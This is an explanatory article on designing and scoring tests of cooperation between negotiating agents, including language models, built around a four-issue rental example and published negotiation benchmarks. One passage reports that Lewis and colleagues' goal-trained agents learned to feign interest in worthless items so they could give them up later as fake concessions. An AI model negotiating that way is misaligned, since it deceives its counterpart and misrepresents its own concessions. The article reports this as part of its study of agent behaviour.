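# Measuring cooperation in conversations between agents with conflicting goals

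## What cooperation means when goals conflict

Two agents have conflicting goals when each prefers outcomes that the other would rather avoid. An agent is any party to a conversation that pursues a goal, and the other party is its counterpart. An agent may be a person or a language model (a program trained on text to write text) that someone has given a goal and a role. Conflicting goals rarely rule out cooperation. A buyer and a seller disagree about the price, but both lose if the sale falls through. They cooperate when they exchange information, concede points that matter little to them, and reach an agreement that each prefers to no agreement.

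To measure this, researchers set up conversations in which such an outcome exists and check whether the agents reach it. The ideas come mostly from game theory and from studies of labour negotiations in the 1960s. AI researchers later used them to test systems that negotiate in ordinary language.

### A rental with four issues

A small example with fixed numbers can define most of the terms. A landlord and a tenant must agree on the rent, the length of the lease, the repairs the landlord will pay for, and the month the lease starts. The table shows the landlord's points before the slash and the tenant's after it. Each side sees only its own points.

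| Issue | Options and points (landlord/tenant) | | |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rent | low 0/40 | middle 20/20 | high 40/0 |
| Lease | one year 0/10 | two years 20/5 | three years 40/0 |
| Repairs | none 10/0 | some 5/20 | full 0/40 |
| Start | May 0/0 | June 5/5 | July 10/10 |

An agent's score is the sum of its points over the four issues, up to a maximum of 100. If the talks fail, the landlord looks for another tenant and the tenant looks for another flat, and each of these alternatives is worth 30 points. This is the agent's reservation value, and the agent should refuse any deal worth less. The two agents make joint progress when each ends above its reservation value by its own scoring.

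Rent is a distributive issue, meaning that one side's gain is the other's equal loss. The landlord and tenant also disagree on lease length and repairs, but they weight these issues differently. With a three-year lease instead of a one-year lease, the landlord gains 40 points and the tenant loses 10. With full repairs instead of none, the tenant gains 40 and the landlord loses 10. Such issues are integrative, because both sides benefit from trading one for another. The start date is a compatible issue because both want July, though they may not know they agree.

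Suppose the two sides compromise on all four issues, settling each at a point between their preferred options, with a middle rent, a two-year lease, some repairs and a June start. Each side scores 50, well above 30. Suppose instead that the landlord agrees to full repairs in return for a three-year lease, with the rent still in the middle and a July start. Each side then scores 70. Exchanging repairs for lease length is a trade across issues, which negotiation researchers call logrolling. Each side gives way on an issue that matters less to it in return for one that matters more. This trade accounts for 15 of the 20 points that each side gains over the first agreement.

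The other five come from the start date, where the tenant and landlord compromised on June even though they wanted the same date. Such mistakes are easy to make. In a review of negotiation psychology, De Dreu (2014) describes a fixed-pie perception, in which people who lack information about the other side's priorities assume that its preferences directly oppose their own. A tenant who assumes that the landlord wants May will count June as a success.

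Compromise and good cooperation are therefore different things, and a test that rewards meeting in the middle will give full marks to a deal that wastes 40 points. Joint efficiency, the two sides' combined score as a share of the highest combined score available, shows this waste. The highest combined score here is 140, so the all-round compromise reaches about 71% and the trade 100%. The Pareto frontier is the set of deals that nobody can improve for one side without hurting the other. Of the 81 possible deals in the rental, seven lie on it, and only three of those leave both sides above 30. All three combine a three-year lease, full repairs and a July start, and differ only in the rent, which splits the points 50/90, 70/70 or 90/50. The landlord and the tenant therefore still have conflicting interests over the rent after they have found every joint gain.

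Conceding does not prove that an agent is cooperating either. A concession is a move to an offer that is worse for the agent making it and better for the counterpart. For example, a landlord who moves from no repairs to some loses 5 points and gives the tenant 20. An agent concedes too much, or capitulates, when it accepts a deal below its own reservation value. A tenant who accepts high rent, three years, no repairs and a July start gets 10 points, 20 fewer than by walking away. This deal is still on the Pareto frontier, and its joint efficiency of about 79% is higher than that of the all-round compromise. A measure of combined value would rank it above the compromise, so a test also has to check each side's result against its reservation value.

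### Fixed-sum and mixed-motive conflict

Thomas Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) gave this mixture of interests its standard vocabulary. It treats pure conflict, where the interests of two antagonists are completely opposed, as "a special case" that hardly arises even in war. In such a fixed-sum (or zero-sum) game, such as chess, more for one side always means less for the other. In most real conflicts the sum varies, and some outcomes are worse for both sides than others. Winning therefore means gaining relative to one's own values rather than relative to the adversary, which an agent can do through accommodation as well as pressure. A union, for example, may do best when it gets what it wants without having to strike.

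In one of Schelling's examples, Sherlock Holmes and Professor Moriarty are on separate trains, unable to communicate, and each must decide whether to get off at the next station. If Holmes wins a prize when they choose different stations and Moriarty wins it when they choose the same one, the game is pure conflict. If both win a prize for choosing the same station, whichever it is, the game is pure coordination. The ordinary case lies between these two, where both gain by meeting but Holmes gains more at one station and Moriarty at another. Schelling called these mixed-motive games because the players are both partners and competitors.

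Plotting every outcome as a point, with one side's score on each axis, shows whether a game is mixed-motive. In pure conflict, any move from one point to another that helps one side hurts the other. In a mixed-motive game, at least one move does this and at least one other helps both sides. In the rental example, going from 50/50 to 70/70 helps both sides, while going from 70/70 to 90/50 helps the landlord but hurts the tenant. Even haggling over a single price is mixed-motive if both sides would be worse off without a deal. De Dreu describes the mixed motive of negotiation as an incentive to reach some agreement together with an incentive to reach the one that is best for oneself.

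Richard Walton and Robert McKersie built a theory of bargaining on the same mixture in *A Behavioral Theory of Labor Negotiations* (1965). According to Walsh, in *A classic negotiation framework, still applicable after 50 years*, they worked from transcripts of labour negotiations and interviews with both sides. In their account, distributive bargaining divides a fixed sum, and negotiators rely mainly on power and on convincing the other side that they have it. In integrative bargaining, negotiators look for common or complementary interests, mainly by exchanging accurate information. Cutcher-Gershenfeld, McKersie and Walton (1989), in *Negotiating Transformation*, restate the theory with its two other processes, which are shaping the parties' attitudes to each other and bargaining within each party. Bargaining within a party matters because a negotiator often acts for another person or organisation,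 called the principal, such as the members of a union or a landlord who negotiates through software.

According to Fells (1998), in *Overcoming the Dilemmas in Walton and McKersie's Mixed Bargaining Strategy*, Walton and McKersie thought that few labour negotiations were purely about enlarging the joint gain or purely about dividing it. The ideal negotiator would first enlarge the gain and then compete for a share of it. In practice the two sets of tactics interfere with each other. A landlord who admits that full repairs cost only 10 points makes it easy to find the trade of repairs for a longer lease, but also invites the tenant to demand the repairs for nothing. Early openness is risky for anyone who expects to compete later, and a counterpart who seems cooperative may only be waiting for an advantage. As a result, parties seldom share their private information freely, which *LLM Information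 Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (2026) identifies as a recurring obstacle to joint gains.

The negotiation scholar James Sebenius objected to the labels "distributive" and "integrative" in a 2015 article that Indisputably's *Symposium Book Club* summarises. On this view, the labels fit negotiators' behaviour but not the issues, and linking a supposedly distributive issue to another can produce a joint gain. In the rental example, if the deal starts with high rent and a one-year lease, and the landlord lowers the rent to the middle level in return for a three-year lease, the landlord gains 20 points and the tenant 10, even though on rent alone one side's gain is the other's loss. The labels are still useful for describing a table of points, as long as they aren't taken to predict how an issue must be settled. Besides trades, Pruitt (1983), in *Achieving Integrative Agreements*,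 identifies two other sources of joint gains, which are increasing the available resources and compensating the side that gives way with something unrelated.

### Three kinds of conversation

Most tests use one of three settings, and joint progress has a different meaning in each.

In bargaining, the agents talk until they sign a deal or give up. Joint progress means a deal above both agents' reservation values, and the deal's distance from the Pareto frontier measures how much value they missed. The issues under negotiation determine what such a test can reveal. *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (2026) notes that much work on language models has a buyer and a seller haggle over a price, which is often a single distributive issue. With only one issue, agents can reach a deal or fail to, but they can't trade a concession on one issue for a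 gain on another. The study instead has a hiring manager and a job candidate negotiate terms such as salary, signing bonus, vacation days and start date, with private payoff tables that mix distributive, integrative and compatible issues.

A social dilemma is a game in which each side does better by defecting, yet both do better if both cooperate. Suppose the landlord and the tenant have signed the lease, and each now decides whether to look after the flat or neglect it, without seeing the other's choice. If both take care of it, each gets 3 points, and if both neglect it, each gets 1. If only one neglects it, that side gets 4 and the other gets 0. Neglect therefore earns a side one point more whatever the other does, but if both sides reason this way, they end with 1 each. In the version with talk, they can discuss their plans first. Their messages are cheap talk, which means that sending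 them doesn't affect the score and they bind nobody. Joint progress here means that both score more than they would if both defected. Since there is no deal to sign, the evidence of cooperation is what the agents do after talking, and promises don't count if neglect follows.

Debate is an unusual case because any common gain goes to a third party. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed it as a way for people to supervise AI systems on questions too hard for them to judge unaided. Two agents each give an answer, then take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides who won. In one example, the question is where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice argues that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited one takes only two weeks. The game is zero-sum, so the debaters cannot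 make joint progress as measured by their own scores, but the judge may come away with a better answer than either debater alone would have supplied. This depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie, which Irving and colleagues treat as a question for experiment. Concessions are also judged differently in debate. If Alice switches from Alaska to Hawaii halfway through, she should lose, even though people might admire her for changing her mind in an ordinary discussion.

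### From trained negotiators to language-model agents

In an early large test of bargaining in free text, *Deal or No Deal?* (2017), Lewis, Yarats and colleagues paid pairs of online workers to divide a handful of books, hats and balls by chat. Each worker saw private values for the items, which added up to 10 points, and both scored zero if they failed to agree. Of the 5,808 dialogues, 80% ended in agreement, and 77% of the agreed deals were Pareto optimal.

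The researchers then trained neural networks to imitate the dialogues. The imitators wrote fluent English but compromised too readily, averaging 4.7 points against people, who averaged 5.8. The team trained a network further by having it negotiate with a fixed copy of the imitator, using its own score as the reward. They also had it simulate ways the conversation might continue before it chose each message. This agent outscored its human partners, 4.6 to 4.2. But its own average was no higher than the imitator's, and the people now did worse, so it had not won by Schelling's definition. Of the deals it reached, 82% were on the frontier, compared with 66% for the imitator. But agreement fell from 77% to 57%, largely because the agent tended to rephrase the same demand repeatedly, and people often preferred zero points to giving in.

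Lewis and colleagues also found that their goal-trained agents feigned interest in items that were worthless to them so that they could later give these up as a "compromise". The agents developed this behaviour in pursuit of points, without anyone designing it. It does not count as a concession under the definition above, because the agent gave up nothing it valued. To distinguish it from a real concession, a reader would need the agent's private values as well as the transcript.

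Those networks could do only one task, after training on thousands of examples of it. *Let's Negotiate!* (Zhan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes how researchers then began to use general-purpose language models, which need only instructions and perhaps a few examples. To make such a model into an agent, a researcher writes a text that the model receives before the conversation starts. The text sets out the role, the rules and the goal, which is usually a private table of points like the landlord's column in the rental. A program then passes messages between the two sides. Because the goal exists only in that text, the same model becomes the tenant if the researcher swaps the table.

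The wording around the score table matters too. In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (2026), a study of negotiations among several parties, a prompt lists the score of every option and also explains the priorities in words. It describes one option as worth clearly more than any other and adds that, among the agent's other favourites, "none of them is worth a war". An agent with that sentence in its instructions already has advice on where to yield, so a tester should not credit the model with working it out.

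*Evaluating Language Model Agency through Negotiations* (Davidson, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2024) also used a rental as its test case. According to a summary from EPFL, the Swiss technical university, each agent first writes a private note to organise its thoughts and then a public message. The agents see the public messages so far, and the game ends when they agree or after ten turns. The researchers paired models with copies of themselves (self-play) and with different models (cross-play). In self-play on a purely distributive issue, a model always averages half the points in the games it completes, however well it bargains, so only the share of completed games is informative. If there are compatible issues or the agents weight issues differently, both copies can get more than half, and the score then gives some information about cooperation.

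More recent agents nearly always reach a deal. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), language-model agents bargained in a supply-chain setting where each side held private information. They agreed in 98.9% of cases and achieved 95.4% of the available gains. But they took about three rounds on average, while ideally rational negotiators would have needed 1.25. After accounting for the cost of delay, the agents kept 66.2% of the gains, compared with 96.4% for ideally rational negotiators.

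## Building a conversation with a known degree of conflict

The rental is easy to score because the tester knows every number in it. To build a conversation like this, a tester chooses the payoffs, the counterpart and the rules, and each choice affects how a failure can be interpreted. If two agents don't reach a deal, they may have bargained badly, no acceptable deal may have existed, or the program running the test may have missed an acceptance.

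### Payoffs

Many testers give each agent a secret table of points. The method comes from the "scoreable games" that teachers of negotiation use in class. *Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness* (Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues, 2023) adapts one of these games for language models. Six parties negotiate over five issues in a project such as a new airport. One party proposes the project and another funds it, while the others stand to gain from it, want conditions on it or oppose it. Each party has its own points for every option, up to a total of 100, and a minimum score (its reservation value). A deal passes if it exceeds the minimum of at least five parties, including the proposer and the funder. About 55 of the 720 possible deals meet this condition.

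A tester can use the tables to calculate what every proposal was worth to each party, and so distinguish arithmetic errors from poor bargaining. GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, made proposals below its own minimum 19% of the time, compared with 1.4% for its successor GPT-4, so some of its failures had little to do with the other parties. A tester can also make the game harder without changing the story by raising the minimum scores. As the number of passing deals fell from 55 to 30 to 17, GPT-4's success rate fell from 81% to 65% to 30%. Each rate is based on about 20 runs and is uncertain by about 20 percentage points either way, so only the fall to 30% is clear.

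The story can reveal some of the parties' preferences before they talk. GPT-4 guessed 61% of the preferences correctly from its own instructions before any conversation, presumably because some are predictable, such as environmentalists wanting environmental protection. A test of whether agents learn from each other should therefore use a possible trade that the story doesn't hint at. For example, an agent can guess that a landlord wants a high rent, but it would have to learn from the conversation that a particular tenant hardly minds a three-year lease.

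*Evaluating Language Model Agency through Negotiations* builds its rental games from separate types of issue. Rent is a distributive issue, with eleven values from $500 to $1,500 that are worth 0 to 10 points to the landlord and 10 to 0 to the tenant. The length of the lease is a compatible issue, since both sides gain a point with each step from 6 months up to 36. A game becomes integrative when the two sides weight the same issues differently. A compatible issue shows whether the agents discover that they agree, and a pair of weighted issues shows whether they can trade.

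The models of 2023, now long out of date, performed very differently on compatible and opposed issues. Playing against itself on one compatible issue, GPT-4 reached agreement in only 58% of games, but in those it got 99% of the available points. Anthropic's Claude 2 agreed in 75% of games and got 61%. On two opposed issues with different weights, where splitting everything down the middle gives each side 50%, no model's agreed deals averaged more than 56%, so the models gained little by trading one issue for the other.

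In those games, a failed negotiation scores zero and every deal scores at least zero, so an agent can't capitulate, however bad the terms it accepts. To measure capitulation, a game needs reservation values, such as the 30 points in the rental, that are higher than the scores of its worst deals.

Testers can also state goals in words. Abdelnabi and colleagues kept their point tables but told some parties to be greedy or to sabotage the talks, without telling them which deals to propose. GPT-4 proposed deals that fit these instructions, but GPT-3.5 did not. When the project's proposer was greedy, the success rate dropped from 81% to 27%. Testers can use this design to see how an attitude changes the outcome when the interests stay the same.

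A goal stated only in words is closer to how people instruct software. A tenant might write "get me a reasonable rent and don't let them leave the repairs to me". But without numbers nobody can calculate a Pareto frontier or joint efficiency, so a human or another model has to judge the result. The tester can instead give the agent the goal in words and keep a matching table of payoffs for scoring. If the score is low, the agent may have misread its principal's priorities or bargained badly for them. Asking the agent to rank the issues before the talks begin helps tell these apart.

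### The compatibility ratio

To vary how far the goals conflict, testers need a number for it. *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (Yao, Zou and Hawkins, 2026) uses the compatibility ratio, M/C. M is the highest total score the two agents can reach together, and C is the sum of the highest scores each could get if it chose everything alone. In the rental, the best joint total is 140 and each agent could get 100 by choosing everything itself, so M/C = 140/200 = 0.7.

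The ratio runs from 0.5 to 1.0 as long as nobody can score below zero. It can't be lower because the pair can always give one agent everything it wants, and the larger of two maximums is at least half of their sum. Yao and colleagues ran their experiment, in which two agents buy from a shared stock of resources, at three levels:

- At 1.0, some deal gives both agents their separate maximum. This happens when they want the same options, and also when each cares only about issues that don't matter to the other. They still have to find that deal.
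- At 0.8, even the best deal costs the pair a fifth of what they would like to have in total.
- At 0.5, with equal maximums, the two together can't score more than one of them could alone. Trading creates nothing extra, and they can only divide what there is. They can still both lose, because agents who together order more of a resource than exists get nothing.

*Evaluating Language Model Agency through Negotiations* gives a quick way to find the best total for opposed issues whose points rise in equal steps. Each issue goes entirely to the side with more points at stake. In the rental, the rent, lease and repairs contribute 40 points each, and the compatible start date adds 20, for a total of 140.

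A tester can move the rental up or down this scale. If the rent is fixed before the talks begin, the other three issues give 100/120, or about 0.83. If the rent, the lease and the repairs are each worth 40 points to both sides, and neither side cares about the start date, the result is 120/240, or 0.5.

The ratio doesn't show where the joint gain comes from. For example, suppose a game has one distributive issue worth 60 points and one compatible issue worth 40. The best total is 60 + 80 = 140 and each side's maximum is 100, so the ratio is again 0.7, but the agents have nothing to trade. An agent could do perfectly in that game and badly in the rental, so a tester should report the types of issue along with the ratio.

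The ratio also leaves out the reservation values, which a tester can set separately. In the rental example, it is 0.7 whether the reservation values are 30 or 50. At 30, 40 of the 81 deals leave both sides better off than no deal, so two agents could make joint progress almost by chance. At 50, only six deals do. The all-round compromise gives each side 50 points, which is then no better than no deal, so the agents have to find at least part of the joint gain to make any progress.

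### Cases with no acceptable deal

If every scenario contains a good deal, an agent that always agrees to something will look competent. Some scenarios should therefore have no deal that both sides can accept, so the right result is to walk away.

In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) had five models from 2025 haggle over items from online listings. Each pairing negotiated over 400 items for which the buyer's limit was above the seller's, so both could gain, and 200 for which it was below, so any sale meant a loss for at least one side. When both sides could gain, every model agreed to a price at which it lost money less than 1% of the time. When they could not, GPT-4.1 as the seller sold at a loss in 2.3% of cases on average, and in 11.5% when the buyer was o3, another OpenAI model. This weakness would hardly have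 shown without the 200 items on which both sides could not gain. The instructions also told every agent to check its gain or loss before acting, so agents with plainer instructions may well do worse.

If each side in the rental game has a reservation value of 75, no deal is acceptable to both, because they would need 150 points and the best total is 140. The 70/70 deal is a good trap because it has a joint efficiency of 100%, yet each side should refuse it. For the test to be fair, the instructions must not imply that an acceptable deal exists, and they should be the same in every game apart from the numbers.

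### Checking every scenario

Before using a scenario, the tester should list every possible deal and calculate both agents' scores for each. For the rental, this takes a few lines of code, and 720 deals are no harder to list than 81. The list shows the best joint total, the Pareto frontier and the number of acceptable deals. It also helps the tester catch mistakes, since one mistyped number can turn an integrative issue into a compatible one or unintentionally leave no acceptable deal.

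The tester also has to decide how to treat deals that are worth exactly as much to a party as its best alternative. *PieArena* (2026) distinguishes deals that give every party at least the value of its best alternative from those that give every party more. It lets an indifferent party walk away, since a deal also brings risk and effort. In the rental, 51 deals give both sides at least 30 points, but only 40 give both more than 30. In the other 11, at least one side gets exactly 30 and gains nothing by signing. A side in that position makes no mistake by refusing, and if it accepts, the pair has still not made joint progress.

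Yao and colleagues also tested whether each model could solve the scenarios alone. They gave each model full information about both sides and kept only the scenarios that every model solved on the first attempt. If two of these models later missed the best allocation in conversation, the puzzle was not too hard for them. This makes failures much easier to interpret, but the results apply only to puzzles that these models find easy, and any model added later has to pass the same test.

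### When full efficiency is out of reach

When both sides keep their values private, even a perfectly rational pair may be unable to reach the best joint total every time, as the economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 for a simple sale. Using that total as the yardstick may therefore set the standard too high.

In their setting, a seller owns one indivisible item that a buyer may want. Each knows what the item is worth to itself, but knows only the range and the probabilities of the other's value. The two values are independent, and their ranges overlap, so neither side can be sure that a sale would benefit both. Both care only about their average gain. Under these conditions, no bargaining procedure can achieve all of the following when both sides act in their own interest:

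- the item changes hands whenever the buyer values it more than the seller does
- neither side expects to lose by taking part
- no outsider puts in money

The theorem covers free conversation as well as sealed bids or any other procedure.

Each side can gain by misstating its limit. Suppose a landlord would accept a rent of $900 and a tenant would pay up to $1,000. A neutral program asks both for their limits and sets the rent halfway between. If both are honest, the rent is $950. If the tenant reports $920 and the landlord is honest, the rent falls to $910. But if the landlord also misstates its limit and reports $980, the reported limits no longer overlap and the deal fails, although both would have gained from it.

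The program could remove any reason to lie by ensuring that neither side's report affects its own price. The tenant would pay the landlord's limit of $900, and the landlord would receive the tenant's limit of $1,000. Somebody else would have to supply the missing $100. By the theorem, no rule that removes the reason to lie can bring about every worthwhile deal without outside money.

The loss can be substantial. Suppose the buyer's and seller's values are each equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. If every worthwhile sale took place, the average gain would be 1/6. Under the best possible rules without a subsidy, a sale takes place only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 1/4. The average gain is then 9/64, or about 84% of the full amount. Agents that captured 84% of the gains would have matched the best that rational traders can do, but if they were scored against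 the full amount, they would seem to have wasted about a sixth of the value.

Bergemann and colleagues mention the theorem as context for their finding that even the strongest models left some gains unrealised. It doesn't explain every shortfall, though. If the two ranges don't overlap, so that both sides know from the start that a deal would benefit both, a price between the ranges always works. The theorem also doesn't apply directly to a negotiation with four issues, although the landlord in the rental has a similar reason to exaggerate the cost of repairs. It also assumes self-interested agents, and two language models that tell each other the truth can do better than a rational pair. The same candour could leave a model much worse off against a counterpart that lies.

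The tester therefore has to work out how well rational negotiators would do in each game. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* did this for its supply-chain setting, where rational negotiators lose very little efficiency, so private information can't explain most of the language models' shortfall from full efficiency. For a game without a known solution, the tester can report the share of the best joint total that the agents reached and say that 100% may not be attainable.

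### Choosing the counterpart

The simplest counterpart is a copy of the same model. Self-play needs no second system, and it shows whether a model can find joint gains with a partner that reasons as it does. But the results may not carry over to other partners. In *Evaluating Language Model Agency through Negotiations*, Google's chat-bison reached agreement in only 19% of self-play games but in 43% of games against other models, while Claude 2's rate fell from 61% in self-play to 50% against other models. A different partner may exploit a model's willingness to give way, even if the model cooperates well with its copy. A model that deadlocks with its copy may still cooperate well with a more flexible partner.

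In cross-play, a model's score depends partly on the models it is paired with. Among the five models that Bergemann and colleagues tested, the buyer's share of the gains ranged from 12%, for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash against o3, to 62%, for o3 against DeepSeek-V3. In the airport game, replacing GPT-4 with GPT-3.5 as the project's proposer cut the success rate from 81% to 50% and left everyone worse off. A ranking based on one opponent would be of little use, so each model should face the same set of opponents. Bergemann and colleagues ran all 25 combinations of buyer and seller on the same 600 items. The number of combinations rises quickly with the number of models, and ten models would need 100.

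A scripted simulator makes offers by a fixed formula, and a language model may put them into words. *TERMS-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues for this kind of counterpart because the tester knows its hidden limits and rules, and can attribute differences in the results to the agent. A script is also cheap to run and exactly repeatable. However, it can cooperate only in ways its programmer allowed for. If the script can't recognise an offer to trade repairs for a longer lease, an agent that proposes one gets no credit. Another agent may score well just by learning the script's patterns.

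Human counterparts matter most if the agent will eventually deal with people. They also do things that a simulation may leave out, such as taking nothing rather than giving in, as many of Lewis and colleagues' human partners did. But people are slow and expensive, and they learn and tire from game to game. For most purposes it makes sense to compare agents against a fixed set of models, use a script to investigate particular failures, and then confirm the main findings in a smaller number of games with people.

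### Setting the rules

Most tests stop after about ten rounds, and telling the agents this can change the outcome. In *Evaluating Language Model Agency through Negotiations*, GPT-4 often failed to finish when the round number wasn't displayed. Two copies would get as close as $900 and $1,000 on the rent, then make smaller and smaller concessions until the rounds ran out. When the researchers displayed the round number, GPT-4's agreement rate rose by almost 50%, while GPT-3.5's changed little. Displaying it also lets the agent that speaks last hold out and then make a take-it-or-leave-it offer. Showing the number is still better for most tests, as long as each agent speaks last equally often.

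Free text lets agents explain, persuade and mislead, but it is hard to score. If a landlord writes "flats like this go for $1,200", a program can't determine whether this is an offer. Bergemann and colleagues therefore gave their agents separate commands for sending a message, making an offer, responding to an offer and leaving the talks. *How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?* (Bianchi, Chia and colleagues, 2024) had used labelled fields for the same purpose, one for the message and another for the proposed trade.

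This structure can affect the outcome. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) reports better results under structured protocols than in unstructured chat, so scores from the two aren't comparable. To measure what the talk contributes, a tester can run the same game without it. *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) did this with a sale in which the seller would take no less than $225,000 and the buyer would pay no more than $235,000, running it once in natural language and once with only alternating offers.

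A tester can compare an agent's private notes with what it says in public. If a tenant agent writes that it will accept a lease of at most two years, then offers three in its next message, it is not following its own plan. But the instructions for writing notes can change the result more than the choice of model does. When Abdelnabi and colleagues told GPT-4 to score earlier deals, infer the others' preferences, list candidate deals, choose one and plan ahead in the airport game, it succeeded in 15% of runs. Without the instructions to score earlier deals and list candidates, it succeeded in 81%. When they also removed the instruction to infer preferences, it succeeded in 60%. Comparing models is therefore fair only if they all get the same instructions, and even then those instructions may suit one model better than another.

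Who moves first and which role an agent plays also affect its score, in ways that are hard to predict. In the games that Bianchi and colleagues ran, the first player to propose a division of money nearly always came out ahead, but the second player usually won when exchanging resources. GPT-4 won 76% of the decisive games when it moved second against Claude 2.1, and Claude 2.1 won 72% when it moved second. In their sales games, the seller made the first offer and the buyer usually got the better price. The seller also named the first price in the sales that Bergemann and colleagues ran, but took most of the gains in nearly every pairing. Since no fixed correction works for both, the tester should have every agent play both roles and open half the games in each.

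The experimenter must also define what counts as an agreement. *Evaluating Language Model Agency through Negotiations* counted a "soft" agreement when the two agents' private notes listed the same acceptable terms, and a "hard" one when both agents had also written a set phrase, "We agree on all issues". Claude 2 reached agreement with a copy of itself in 61% of games under the soft rule and 26% under the hard rule. Much of the difference reflects whether the model remembered to write the phrase. A safer method is to number the offers and let an agent accept one by its number. The program then has the exact terms, and a single acceptance ends the game.

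Finally, the tester decides when promises become binding. In most bargaining tests, nothing binds until one side accepts a complete offer. *A Benchmark for Multi-Party Negotiation Games from Real Negotiation Data* (Benac, Ma and colleagues, 2026) instead studies negotiations in which the parties make binding commitments one at a time, as they often do in diplomacy. The order of the commitments then matters. If the landlord and the tenant first bind themselves to a two-year lease, the best joint total falls from 140 to 125, and if they then settle on some of the repairs, it falls to 110. Neither compromise looks harmful when they make it. Binding commitments made one at a time therefore test whether agents look ahead, while complete offers give a clearer test of whether they can find a trade.

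Such choices change what a test measures, so Benac and colleagues advise comparing only results obtained under the same rules. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* gives a similar warning, citing a reproduction of the airport benchmark in which results depended on the model and the software settings.

### A specification for the rental

The following settings are enough to run the rental as a test of two models, A and B.

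| Element | Setting |
|---|---|
| Goal | Score as many points as possible for the principal; no deal is worth the reservation value |
| Reservation values | 30 for each side, or 75 for each side in the games with no acceptable deal |
| Information | Each agent sees only its own points and may say anything about them, true or false |
| Length | Ten rounds with one turn for each agent, and the round number on display |
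| Each turn | A private note, a public message and, if the agent wishes, a numbered offer covering all four issues |
| Ending | One agent accepts the other's latest offer or walks away, or time runs out |
| Binding | Only an accepted offer binds |
| Pairings | A with B, A with A, and B with B |

If the agents play only one table, the result may depend on its details. The rental has 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 equivalent versions. Any of the rent, the lease and the repairs can be the distributive issue, the landlord can care more about either of the other two, and the best start date can be May or July. Each version has the same compatibility ratio and the same number of acceptable deals, but the agents have to find a different trade or a different start date.

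For A against B, each version needs four arrangements, with A as the landlord or the tenant and A or B opening. Playing each arrangement four times across the 12 versions makes 12 × 4 × 4 = 192 games. The models should choose words with some randomness, or the repeats will be nearly identical. With an agreement rate near 50%, 192 games give a margin of error of about ±7 percentage points, compared with about ±22 points for 20 games. The real margin is somewhat wider, because games on the same version tend to resemble each other. Self-play has no roles to swap, but the number of games should stay the same.

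In the version with no acceptable deal, playing each arrangement twice gives 96 games per pairing. That is enough to detect an agent that often capitulates, but one that never does so in those 96 games could still capitulate about 3% of the time in general.

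## Scoring the outcome against each side's goals

When a game in the rental test ends, the program has a record of whether the agents signed a deal and what it gives each side. The tester can score this result in several ways, which sometimes rank the same deals differently. With any of these measures, the program, rather than a language model, should do the arithmetic. In the multi-issue games in *PieArena*, GPT-5.2 always calculated payoffs correctly, but GPT-4.1 did so only about 5% of the time.

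### Four deals from the rental

Four possible deals show how the measures differ. In the trade, the landlord gets a three-year lease and the tenant gets full repairs, with a middle rent and a July start. The split settles all four issues halfway. The lopsided trade is the trade with a high rent. In the capitulation, the tenant accepts a high rent, a three-year lease and no repairs, with a July start.

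In the formulas below, x is the landlord's score, y is the tenant's score, a and b are their respective reservation values (30 each), and B is the highest total available (140).

| Measure | Formula | Trade | Split | Lopsided trade | Capitulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points (landlord/tenant) | x and y | 70/70 | 50/50 | 90/50 | 100/10 |
| Gain over reservation value | x − a and y − b | 40/40 | 20/20 | 60/20 | 70/−20 |
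| Joint efficiency | (x + y) / B | 100% | 71% | 100% | 79% |
| Share of available surplus | (x + y − a − b) / (B − a − b) | 100% | 50% | 100% | 62.5% |
| Distance from the Pareto frontier | Distance to the nearest frontier deal | 0 | 28 | 0 | 0 |
| Nash product | (x − a) × (y − b) | 1,600 | 400 | 1,200 | excluded |
| Landlord's share of the gains | (x − a) / (x + y − a − b) | 50% | 50% | 75% | undefined |

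The simplest measure is the agreement rate, the number of games that end in a deal divided by the number played. It isn't in the table because it describes a set of games rather than a single deal. All four deals count equally towards it, including the capitulation. In *Can Large Language Models Extend Their Agentic Capabilities to Goal Pursuit*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) had language models buy items from online listings, with a target price for each. Ranking by agreement rate would put DeepSeek-v4-Flash, replying without reasoning first, above Qwen3.8-Flash in the setup that suited it best, even though DeepSeek was the worse buyer. DeepSeek reached agreement in 97% of its negotiations but paid its target price or less in under 2%, while Qwen agreed in 91% and met its target in 29%.

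Each side's gain over its reservation value shows whether the agents made joint progress, which they did in every deal except the capitulation. It doesn't show how much more they could have gained. In the split, for example, each side gained 20 points when both could have gained 40. Averages can also hide bad deals. A tenant who gains 60 points in half its games and loses 20 in the other half has the same average as one who gains 20 every time.

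### Joint efficiency and surplus

The split reaches 71% of the best joint total but only 50% of the available surplus, which is the most that the two sides together can gain over having no deal. The percentages differ because joint efficiency counts the 60 points that the landlord and tenant would have had between them without a deal, while the share of surplus excludes them. If the reservation values rise to 50, the split still has a joint efficiency of 71%, but its share of the surplus drops to zero. Both measures rank the capitulation above the split, though, so the tester should count the surplus only when both sides gain.

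*PieArena* reports the share of surplus under the name "normalized total pie". In its job-offer game, 23 pairs of business students averaged 87%. GPT-5 averaged 96% when paired with a copy of itself, and Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 75%.

Those averages include only the games with a verified deal, so they can make an agent that often fails to reach one look better than an agent that always does. When the researchers had Gemini 2.5 Flash keep track of the negotiation and plan each turn, its average rose from 75% to 86%, but the number of games with a verified deal fell from 20 to 12 out of 20. If the other eight games count as zero, the average falls from 75% to 52%.

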